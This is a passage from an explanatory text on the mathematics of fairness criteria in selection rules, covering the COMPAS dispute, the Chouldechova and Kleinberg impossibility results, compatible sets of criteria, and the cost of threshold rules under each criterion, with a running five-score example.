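An auditor who saw only selection rates could not tell the first rule from the third, even though the first ignores the applications and the third selects 70% of the people who would repay. The auditor might also object to the second rule without knowing that its error rates are equal. The paper therefore recommends checking whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions from selection rates. This is sensible, but many auditors rely on selection rates because they have no outcome data, so they would have to estimate the base rates.

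In practice a selector may accept small gaps between groups. Smola and Smola prove that this limits how useful a rule can be, measured by T − F, the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chance of selection. In each group, T − F is at most the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, divided by the gap in base rates.

In the five-score example, the rule that takes the top 500 of each group reaches this limit. It selects both groups at the same rate, and the groups' true positive rates differ by 5.36 points, as do their false positive rates. Dividing 0.0536 by the base-rate gap of 0.12 gives 0.446, which matches the T − F of 44.6 points in both groups.

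The limit also shows that a selector can narrow the gap in selection rates by becoming less useful. A perfect selector has equalized odds, with T − F = 100 points and selection rates 12 points apart. Rejecting a random half of the people it would have selected would preserve equalized odds but cut T − F to 50 points and the gap to 6. As it randomly rejects more people, both keep shrinking, and the gap reaches zero only when it selects nobody.

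The impossibility also applies to methods that transform applicants' features before any decision is made, so that no later model can treat the groups differently. Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ and the transformed features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome, then those features carry no information about the outcome. They tested three such methods on two income datasets and one reoffending dataset. None exceeded the limit, and most fell well below it.

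With more than two possible outcomes, one rule can satisfy both criteria even when the groups' outcomes differ. Suppose a lender distinguishes early repayment, repayment on time and default. The groups have the same share of defaulters, but group A has more early payers and group B has more people who pay on time. A rule that treats both kinds of repayer alike can select the same share of each group, overall and within each outcome, and still favour people who repay.

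*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* gives the general condition that the groups differ only in ways that do not affect the rule's decisions. According to the paper, this is very unlikely unless someone designs the rule or changes the data to achieve it.

### Which sets of criteria are compatible

Defrance and De Bie (2025), in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, worked out which of seven common criteria can hold at the same time. Four are demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity. The other three require groups to have the same share of correct decisions (equal accuracy), the same share of qualified people among those rejected (equal false omission rates) and the same ratio of false negatives to false positives (treatment equality).

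Defrance and De Bie started with one two-by-two table per group, scaled so that its four cells sum to 1. The base rate fixes the totals for qualified and unqualified people, so two cells per group remain free. Each criterion adds one equation linking the two tables. They solved the equations for each combination of criteria and called it possible if every cell could still vary over some range, and if this held for a range of base rates in each group.

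All 21 pairs are possible by this definition, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is. A set is "maximal" if adding any other criterion would make it impossible. There are 12 maximal sets: seven pairs and these five sets of three:

- demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equal false positive rates
- equality of opportunity, equal false positive rates and equal accuracy
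- equality of opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality
- equal false positive rates, equal false omission rates and treatment equality
- predictive parity, equal false omission rates and equal accuracy

*Maximal Fairness* (2023), an earlier version of the work, gave the same count for two groups. The 2025 paper extends the analysis to any number of non-overlapping groups.

The count depends on what "possible" means. The first set of three combines demographic parity and equalized odds, which only an essentially random rule can satisfy when base rates differ. Defrance and De Bie acknowledge this, and note that Barocas and colleagues require decisions to be related to outcomes and therefore call the combination incompatible. In the third and fourth sets, any two criteria imply the remaining one, so meeting all three requires no more than meeting two.

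The definition also excludes some useful rules. It treats demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equal accuracy as impossible together because, at unequal base rates, they hold together only if the true positive rate is exactly 50%. But a selector could aim for that rate. In the five-score example, it could use some randomising, as before, to select 350 people from each group, including half of those qualified, and make 650 correct decisions per group.

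Defrance and De Bie also consider a looser form of demographic parity, which requires the lowest selection rate to be at least a set percentage of the highest. A US hiring guideline sets this percentage at 80%. In the example, the 80% threshold removes most of the conflict with equalized odds, because a rule can satisfy both if its false positive rate is at least 1/26 of its true positive rate. If the true positive rate is 80%, the false positive rate must be at least 3.1%. A perfect selector has no false positives and narrowly misses the threshold, since its selection rate in group B is 79% of that in group A.

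## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the American news outlet ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black people. COMPAS, developed by the company Northpointe, turns a defendant's answers to a survey into a score from 1 to 10. Judges consulted it when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white people were much more likely than Black people to have a low-risk score.

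Northpointe replied that these were the wrong measures. Its analysis showed that people with high-risk scores reoffended about equally often in both groups, and other specialists in risk assessment found that the scores were calibrated. Raghavan points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that the two sides agreed on the data and disagreed only about how to measure bias.

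Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of these defendants (3,696 Black and 2,454 white), who received their scores in 2013 and 2014. The table combines Chouldechova's error rates with counts from *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017). Here, high-risk means a score above 4, and reoffending means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (p) | 51.4% | 39.3% |
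| Marked as high risk (s) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Marked as high risk, among those who did not reoffend (F) | 45% | 23% |
| Marked as high risk, among those who reoffended (T) | 72% | 52% |
| Reoffended, among those marked as high risk (V) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on F and T, while Northpointe based its case on V. Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates even at a cutoff of 7, which some critics preferred because they thought 4 was too low. The gap in false positive rates also remained when she compared only people charged with minor offences who had similar numbers of prior offences.

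### Chouldechova's identity

In a group of n defendants, pnT are marked as high risk and reoffend, while (1 − p)nF are marked as high risk and do not. Among everyone marked as high risk, a share V reoffends and a share 1 − V does not. The ratio of these two kinds of people must be the same either way:

(1 − p)F / (pT) = (1 − V) / V

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

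F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

Chouldechova writes T as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders scored as low risk. For Black defendants the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, and their product is 45%. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which gives 23%.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a precision of 61% and a true positive rate of 62% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. A designer could equalize the false positive rates instead, but then the true positive rates would differ. With a precision of 61% and a false positive rate of 23% in both groups, the score would flag 34% of Black reoffenders and 55% of white reoffenders.

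Chouldechova calls the gaps that ProPublica found a direct consequence of equal precision and unequal base rates. Those two conditions explain why there had to be some gap, but not its full size. The difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was above 1.9. The rest comes from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which is only partly offset by the slightly higher precision for that group.

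These gaps matter when a high-risk mark brings a harsher penalty. Suppose it adds 12 months in custody. Chouldechova shows that the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is then 12 months times the gap in false positive rates, so Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average. Among those who reoffend, the difference is 12 months times the gap in true positive rates, so Black defendants would serve 2.4 months longer on average.

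Equalized odds and predictive parity can still both hold when base rates differ if nobody unqualified is selected. V is then 100% and F is zero in both groups, and T can be equal too. Few selectors can be sure that everyone they accept is qualified, but the college in Google's example met both conditions this way with base rates of 44% and 75%.

Miconi adds a third measure, the number of people marked as high risk divided by the number who reoffend. This "harshness" ratio was 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants, so COMPAS marked more Black people than went on to reoffend, and fewer white people. Miconi proves that when base rates differ, a rule can satisfy at most one of three requirements:

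- equalized odds
- equal precision together with equal false omission rates (the share of reoffenders among people marked as low risk)
- equal harshness ratios

The only exceptions are rules that make no false positives or no false negatives, and rules that treat everyone alike. Parts of the three requirements are still compatible. Since sV = pT, the harshness ratio s/p equals T/V, so groups with the same precision and true positive rate also have the same harshness ratio.

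### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies after someone has chosen a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves a similar result for the scores themselves. It considers calibration within groups and two balance conditions:

- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
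- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the equivalent of equalized odds for scores. The theorem states that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose m people in a group have score v. Calibration means that vm of them are qualified. Their scores also add up to vm.
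2. Adding up over all the scores, the group's total score equals its number of qualified people. Its average score is therefore its base rate p.
3. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. The group's average score is py + (1 − p)x, so py + (1 − p)x = p. This is the equation of a straight line in x and y, with one line for each group.
4. The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives (p(A) − p(B))(y − x) = p(A) − p(B).
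5. If the base rates differ, y − x must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y = 1 and x = 0. Every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the equation in step 4 says only that zero equals zero.

The five-score example shows what happens otherwise.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of everyone (= base rate) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
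| Average score of qualified people (y) | 0.675 | 0.586 |
| Average score of unqualified people (x) | 0.414 | 0.325 |

Both balance conditions fail by 0.089, and both in group A's favour. A perfect score would give each qualified person 1 point and each unqualified person 0. Group A's qualified people fall short of this by 182 points in total. Calibration requires the group's points to add up to its number of qualified people, so its unqualified people must have those 182 points. The same transfer of 182 points occurs in group B. But group A has more qualified people to share the loss (560 against 440) and fewer unqualified people to share the gain (440 against 560). Its members therefore score higher on average in both categories, although the score is equally uncertain about the two groups.

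Better information would narrow both gaps, which would halve if a new score cut the 182 points to 91 in each group. But COMPAS is far from perfect. In Northpointe's own analysis, a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender only about 70% of the time.

The theorem holds for any method of producing scores, including randomised methods, methods that use group membership and, as Raghavan stresses, human judgment. If a judge's estimates of risk are calibrated but imperfect, and one group reoffends at a higher rate than the other, the groups' average estimates must differ among reoffenders, among non-reoffenders or among both.

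If the groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions. A score that gives everyone the base rate always meets them, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. An informative score may still fail if it predicts better for one group than for the other. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if people with identical features must get identical scores, deciding whether any informative score meets all three conditions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

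When a model cannot have both calibration and equal error rates, it usually lacks equal error rates. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a model with low prediction error is often calibrated for each group without extra effort. Nothing similar happens for error rates, so developers who aim only for accuracy tend to get the outcome Northpointe defended, calibrated scores with unequal error rates.

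### Scores and decisions

The two theorems look alike but concern different things.

| | Kleinberg and colleagues | Chouldechova |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A score | A yes-or-no decision |
| What a prediction should mean | Calibration within groups | Predictive parity |
| How errors should fall | Equal average scores among qualified people, and among unqualified people | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates |
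| Exceptions | Equal base rates or perfect prediction | Equal base rates, no false positives, or no true positives |

Neither side of the table implies the other. A calibrated score can lead to unequal precision, as it did earlier with the common cutoff at 0.5. The first version of Chouldechova's paper stated that calibration implies equal precision, and the 2017 version corrected this.

The theorem for scores also applies to a decision if we treat "yes" and "no" as two scores. Calibration then requires more than predictive parity, because the share of rejected applicants who are qualified must also be the same in both groups. The college in Google's example fails this stricter test, since 32% of the majority applicants it rejected were qualified, compared with 64% of the minority applicants it rejected.

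Demographic parity conflicts with calibration for a simpler reason. When applied to scores, it requires both groups to have the same average. But a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so the averages differ whenever the base rates do. A lender who adjusted the scores until the averages matched would have to overstate the chance of repayment in one group or understate it in the other.

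A selector can still combine a calibrated score with demographic parity in its decisions by leaving the scores alone and using a separate cutoff for each group, as when it takes the top 500 applicants from each. A group's base rate is the average of its precision and its false omission rate, weighted by how many people the rule selects and rejects. Equal selection rates give the groups the same weights, so if their base rates differ, their precision or false omission rates must also differ.

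### Tolerating small gaps

Nobody expects exact equality in practice, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. Suppose each of the three conditions holds to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or qualified people in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

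f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105, so either the base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the average score of qualified people must be at least 0.895. With a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for groups whose base rates are 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data and the five-score example.

That does not mean near-equality is easy to reach. If calibration is exact, the equation in step 3 gives the size of the gaps directly:

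p(A)(y(A) − y(B)) + (1 − p(A))(x(A) − x(B)) = (p(A) − p(B))(1 − (y(B) − x(B)))

The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps in average scores. The right side is the gap in base rates, multiplied by how far the score falls short of fully separating qualified from unqualified people in group B. In the example, the right side equals 0.12 × (1 − 0.261), or 0.089. Both gaps could fall to 0.02 only if the average scores of qualified and unqualified people in group B differed by at least 0.83 points instead of 0.26.

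The constraints on decisions are looser than those on scores. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues asked how many combinations of error rates become possible if groups may differ by a few percentage points. They first considered equal accuracy, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. If each of these may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, the share of all pairs of error rates that are possible is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With γ at 5 points, this is 75% when base rates are 20 points apart and 97% when they are 12 points apart. These figures are less encouraging than they sound, because they include the error rates of rules that do worse than a lottery.

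They then replaced accuracy with precision, as in Chouldechova's identity. No simple formula exists for this case, so they counted the solutions by computer on a grid of whole percentages. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and the most when both were near 50%.

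The COMPAS figures can illustrate such a solution. Suppose a court removed the high-risk mark at random from half of the Black defendants who had it and from 22% of the white defendants who had it. The true positive rates would be 36% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, and the false positive rates would be 22% and 18%. Precision would stay at 63% and 59%, so every gap would be within 5 points. But half as many Black reoffenders would be marked high-risk as before, and the court would have treated people differently by race. Raising the cutoff for each group would discard less information than removing marks at random, but it would also identify fewer reoffenders than the original cutoff.

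Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, which covered Ukrainian and Portuguese students, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients and residents of New York. They formed 32 combinations of an outcome and an attribute such as sex or race, and asked whether some set of k people met all three criteria to within the tolerance at a precision of 70%. In 29 of the 32, such a set existed for at least one value of k.

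| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Values of k that worked, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese loans, by sex | 21% and 24% | All |
| Ukrainian mathematics exam, rural and urban | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| New York travel time, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |

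This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the computer chose the sets of people with their outcomes already known. A lender or a court has to choose from features alone, and it may be impossible for any model to find such a set that way. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find models that could.

Their finding that limited capacity helps applies to the difference between the false positive rates, but not to their ratio. A selector with few places accepts few unqualified people, so all false positive rates are small and so are the differences between them. In the five-score example, a selector could take all 100 people in group B who score 0.9 and draw lots to choose 127 of the 200 people in group A with that score. Precision would be 90% in both groups, and both true positive rates would be about 20%. The false positive rates would be 2.9% in group A and 1.8% in group B, about one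 point apart. An unqualified person in group A would still be 1.6 times as likely to be selected, the same ratio as at any other capacity with equal precision and equal true positive rates. That ratio is more serious when people are selected for detention than when they are selected to see an advertisement.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Bell and colleagues in arguing that inconsistent fairness measures need not delay the development of responsible AI. It reports that they used 18 datasets, but they used five. Their results support trying to meet several criteria at once when groups have similar base rates or there are few places to fill, but they do not show that a developer will usually succeed.

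### Keeping calibration and one error rate

An exactly calibrated score can still satisfy one of the two balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to achieve this by withholding information. The method starts with a calibrated score for each group. In the group with the lower errors, it replaces the scores of a random share α of people with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because a random subset has the same base rate as the whole group. Increasing α raises that group's errors proportionally until they match the other group's.

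Suppose the aim is to equalize the average score of qualified people in the five-score example. Group A's average is 0.675 and has to fall to group B's 0.586. Replacing everyone's score in group A would bring it down to 0.56, so the required share is

α = (0.675 − 0.586) / (0.675 − 0.56) = 0.77

The selector would have to replace the scores of 77% of group A with 0.56. The average score of unqualified people in group A would rise from 0.414 to 0.526, and the gap with group B would grow from 0.089 to 0.201. A selector with a cutoff at 0.5 would then accept everyone given 0.56, including those who originally scored 0.1.

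Pleiss and colleagues prove that no better method exists if the original scores cannot be improved. Once calibration and one average are fixed, the equation in step 3 determines the other. They also extend the impossibility theorem by showing that a selector can equalize any one weighted sum of the two kinds of error, but not two different sums unless it predicts perfectly. A weighted sum might, for instance, count a missed diagnosis as three times as bad as a false alarm.

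They tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** They equalized false negatives between women and men, which widened the gap in false positives.
- **Heart disease.** They weighted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives and compared middle-aged people with seniors. The weighted errors were almost equal to begin with, so the method changed little.
- **COMPAS.** They tried to equalize false positives and found it impossible. The least informative calibrated score for white defendants gives each of them their base rate, and even that left white non-reoffenders with a lower average score than Black non-reoffenders.

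Pleiss and colleagues themselves object that the method makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and that it chooses at random who loses out. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful step for COMPAS would be to gather better information about Black defendants. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes giving each group its own information budget instead of discarding scores at random.

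### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

One of the theorems concerns scores that are both calibrated and balanced, and the other concerns decisions with both equal precision and equal error rates. Neither rules out using a calibrated score to make decisions with equal error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) prove in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that this is often possible, even with the same cutoff for every group.

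Their method starts with a decision rule that satisfies equalized odds and, in both groups, has a precision at or above the cutoff and a false omission rate below it. Each selected person then gets a new score equal to the precision in their group, and each rejected person gets a score equal to the false omission rate in theirs. The new scores are calibrated by construction, and the cutoff separates the selected people from the rejected.

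This is possible in the five-score example. In both groups, the selector accepts everyone who scores 0.7 or 0.9. It then draws lots among the people who score 0.5, accepting 13.2% of them in group A and 86.8% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (T) | 72% | 72% |
| False positive rate (F) | 28% | 28% |
| New score of selected people (= precision) | 0.77 | 0.67 |
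| New score of rejected people (= false omission rate) | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A decision-maker who sees only the new scores and applies a cutoff of 0.5 will satisfy equalized odds. They have no reason to treat the groups differently, because a score of 0.67 means a 67% chance of being qualified.

The method still leaves precision unequal, as Chouldechova's identity requires. The new scores also fail both balance conditions, and any calibrated score that predicts imperfectly must fail at least one of them when base rates differ. Two applicants who both scored 0.5 now have very different chances depending on their group, and the decision-maker cannot see this from the new scores. Reich and Vijaykumar reduce the loss of information by choosing the calibrated scores closest to the originals, but some randomisation remains.

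On COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54, the method removed the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar also used an American household survey to simulate a lender that accepts only people with at least a 90% chance of paying, and compared people by education. Here they required only equality of opportunity. The true positive rate went from 79.5% for the more educated group and 66.1% for the less educated group to 72.7% for both. The lender's losses rose by 3%, and keeping the scores calibrated did not increase them further.

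All this depends on knowing the cutoff in advance. Reich and Vijaykumar can allow for a range of cutoffs, but the scores are then less accurate and the method works in fewer cases. Raghavan notes that the person making the decision must also follow the cutoff mechanically. Judges are free to depart from a score, and if they do, equal error rates are no longer guaranteed.

### Comparing or deciding about fewer people

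Beigang (2023) argues in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* that another way to resolve the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity is to apply both to matched groups. Matching is a technique from causal inference that builds comparison groups with similar features.

Suppose an auditor matches the five-score groups by score, keeping as many people as possible. Each group then has 800 people, with the same number at every score and a base rate of 50%. A common cutoff at 0.5 gives both groups a true positive rate of 82.5%, a false positive rate of 42.5% and a precision of 66%.

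The audit has left out the people who made the groups different, who are the 200 from group A who score 0.7 or 0.9 and the 200 from group B who score 0.1 or 0.3. Leaving them out makes sense if the scores reflect differences that the selector may legitimately consider. But if group B's low scores result from worse schools or biased records, the audit removes the evidence of the problem. In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues describe Beigang's argument as conceptual, so how much matching helps with real data is a separate question.

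A rule can also decide only some of the cases. Raghavan describes proposals for classifiers that may pass some cases to a human. If the cases the classifier keeps have the same base rate in both groups, it can meet all the criteria on them. In the example, it could decide about the 1,600 matched people and refer the other 400. But the theorems still apply to the whole process, including the human's decisions, so the unfairness the classifier avoids will reappear in the cases it refers.

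### Choosing between the criteria

If no method satisfies every criterion, somebody has to decide which matters most. Raghavan's survey finds no consensus.

Most specialists in risk assessment insist on calibration, because they see a score as information for a decision-maker and think that correcting injustice is a separate task. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel add that error rates can change even if the rule does not. Suppose 200 more people who score 0.1 apply from group B, and the cutoff stays at 0.5. The group's false positive rate falls from 30% to 23%, although the selector treats every earlier applicant as before. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair, because they can arise even under the best possible predictions, made without regard to group, and even when base rates are equal.

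Those who favour equal error rates look at what happens to people after the prediction. Nathan Srebro, who helped propose equalized odds, says that the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns what to do. She suggests comparing each group's ratio of false positives to false negatives, since a difference may mean that the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error differently depending on the group. In the COMPAS data, there were about 1.5 false positives per false negative among Black defendants and about 0.75 among white defendants.

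This ratio is hard to interpret because it can differ between groups even when a selector weighs errors the same way for everyone. With the calibrated scores in the five-score example, using a cutoff of 0.5 for both groups does weigh errors this way, but it produces 3 false positives per false negative in group A and only 1.5 in group B. A difference in the ratio is a reason to look at the cutoffs, but it cannot show by itself that a selector cares less about one group.

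Other scholars in the survey question the use of prediction. Bernard Harcourt argues that punishment should depend only on what people have done. A court that did this would not have to choose between calibration and equal error rates, although groups with different criminal records would still receive different sentences. Sandra Mayson would keep the predictions but treat high risk as a reason to offer support. The same error rates would then do less harm, since a false positive would lead to unneeded help instead of needless detention. Jenny Davis and colleagues would have hiring algorithms deliberately give higher scores to applicants from underrepresented groups. This gives up calibration to the recorded outcome, but they argue that past discrimination shaped the record and that the record understates what those applicants would contribute.

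## The best selection rule under each criterion, and its cost

### The cutoff without a fairness requirement

Suppose a selector gains 1 for every qualified person it selects and pays a cost c, between 0 and 1, for every person it selects, qualified or not. Selecting a qualified applicant is then worth 1 − c, and selecting an unqualified one is worth −c. An applicant whose chance of being qualified is r is worth, on average,

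r(1 − c) − (1 − r)c = r − c

The selector therefore gains by selecting anyone whose chance of being qualified exceeds c and loses by selecting anyone whose chance is lower. Its best rule is to use c as the cutoff for every group.

Other gains and losses fit the same form. A bank that earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default breaks even when the chance of repayment is 3/(7 + 3), so its c is 0.3.

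*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses this measure of utility to study which defendants courts should detain before trial. Y = 1 means that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The measure treats all violent crimes as equally bad and uses the same c for every detention, although detaining a child's only carer does more harm than detaining someone without children. It also leaves out long-term effects.

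A cost weight c is equivalent to a limit on places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for every c, a selector with places for exactly a certain share of people would choose the same people. A higher c corresponds to fewer places.

### Why the best rule is still a threshold rule

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under demographic parity or equal false positive rates takes the highest scorers in each group, usually with a different cutoff for each group. The proof assumes that the scores are the true chances r(x) and that no two people tie. With ties, the selector may have to draw lots at the cutoff.

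Under demographic parity, the best rule never selects someone over a higher-scoring member of the same group. Suppose a rule selects someone who scores 0.3 and rejects someone in the same group who scores 0.7. Swapping them leaves the group's selection rate unchanged and adds 0.4 to the expected number of qualified people selected.

A one-for-one swap would change the false positive rate, so a criterion that fixes this rate needs a different exchange. Suppose a rule selects 30 people who score 0.3 and rejects 70 people in the same group who score 0.7. Each set contains 21 unqualified people, so replacing the 30 with the 70 does not change the false positive rate. The selector loses 9 qualified people and gains 49, so the number of people selected and the number of qualified people selected both rise by 40. At c = 0.4, the selector's utility rises by 24.

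Under equality of opportunity, a selector can keep the same true positive rate with fewer selections by choosing people with higher scores. For example, 70 people who score 0.3 include 21 qualified people, and so do 30 people who score 0.7. Selecting the 30 instead of the 70 saves the cost of 40 selections, which is 16 at c = 0.4. The theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues does not cover this criterion, but Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, prove that a threshold rule is best for it too, even if the law or the selector allows a small gap between groups.

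The criterion also determines how far apart the cutoffs are. Under demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the best cutoffs average c, because at the best selection rate, selecting one more person from each group brings no net gain. If c is 0.4, the cutoffs might be 0.5 and 0.3.

Group-specific cutoffs preserve the order of applicants within a group but not between groups. If a court detained white defendants with a risk of at least 10% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 20%, it would detain a white defendant with a risk of 15% and release a Black defendant with the same risk. A single cutoff would treat the two alike, a form of equality that Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider important in itself. Group-specific cutoffs may also be unlawful.

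A court could apply different cutoffs to different groups without writing them into a rule. Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making*, model each judge as having a personal cutoff for each group, and assign cases to judges to maximize utility while limiting the gap in detention rates between groups. The method works better when some judges are harsh and others lenient. But the court would be assigning judges partly by the defendant's race, which is open to the same objection as separate cutoffs.

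### The estimated cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness criteria would reduce public safety, using records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Florida county at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years from every recorded feature except race. It predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Each rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS had rated as medium or high risk.

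With a common cutoff, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not later commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the estimated effect of removing such gaps.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees below the common cutoff |
|---|---|---|
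| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court releases a riskier person for each one it detains below the common cutoff. If the court applied demographic parity to all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,010 people, about 170 of them in place of someone riskier.

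These figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the data, published without margins of error, for a court that detains 30% of defendants. They also count arrests rather than crimes, so the true harm from equal detention rates could be smaller if the police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this matters less for violent crime than for minor offences, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violence is similar to that of the offenders victims describe.

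Equal base rates would not by themselves remove the loss from imposing a fairness criterion. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. Under a common cutoff, that group had a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate. The selection rate is the share of people above the cutoff, and groups with the same average risk can differ in that share.

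### Adjusting an existing score

Many selectors already have a score and do not want to rebuild it. Hardt and colleagues showed how to meet equality of opportunity or equalized odds by changing only how the selector turns scores into decisions. The selector needs past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set the rule, but only each applicant's score and group to apply it.

The first step is to calculate each group's false positive rate F and true positive rate T at every possible cutoff. For the five-score example, these rates are as follows.

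| Cutoff | Group A: F | Group A: T | Group B: F | Group B: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 32.1% | 1.8% | 20.5% |
| 0.7 | 25.0% | 69.6% | 12.5% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 47.7% | 87.5% | 30.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 79.5% | 98.2% | 67.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting T against F gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. Each curve starts at the bottom left, where the selector takes nobody, and climbs to the top right, where it takes everyone. The more informative the score is about a group, the further the curve bulges towards the top left.

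For equality of opportunity, the groups' points must be at the same height. A horizontal line across the graph meets each group's curve at that group's cutoff. Every height yields a rule that meets the criterion, so the selector chooses the one with the highest utility. It is easy to find because the loss is a convex function of the height, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. If the curves are smooth, the selector never needs a lottery.

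Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because all the groups must be at the same point, with equal F and equal T. Their curves may cross only at the two corners, or at a point that suits the selector badly. Choosing each person's cutoff at random from two options puts the group's rates on the straight line between the points for those cutoffs. A group can therefore reach any point between its curve and the diagonal, which represents selection by lottery alone.

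The points that every group can reach lie where these areas overlap, and the best point is on the upper edge of the overlap. At each false positive rate, this edge follows the lowest curve. A group whose own curve is higher gets two cutoffs. The selector accepts everyone above the upper cutoff, rejects everyone below the lower one and decides at random for those in between. In doing so, it deliberately ignores some of what it knows about that group.

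Hardt and colleagues also prove that adjusting a nearly ideal score gives a nearly ideal fair rule. They compare the share of people above each cutoff under the actual score with the share under the best possible score, for every group and outcome. If these shares never differ by more than one percentage point, the adjusted rule's expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2.8 points, on a scale where the worst mistake counts as 100. The adjusted rule may still be poor if even the best possible score contains little information about people. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend gathering better data before resorting to adjustment.

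### Who changes places at c = 0.4

In the five-score example with c = 0.4, a selector would maximize utility by selecting everyone who scores 0.5 or more. That is 1,200 people, 820 of them qualified, for a utility of 820 − 0.4 × 1,200 = 340. Each applicant who scores 0.5 adds 0.1 to this total, and each one who scores 0.3 would subtract 0.1.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Qualified people selected | Utility |
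|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 700 | 500 | 820 | 340 |
| Equality of opportunity | 560 | 500 | 750 | 326 |
| Equalized odds | 589 | 538 | 776 | 325 |
| Demographic parity, with fewer places for A | 500 | 500 | 720 | 320 |
| Demographic parity, with more places for B | 700 | 700 | 880 | 320 |

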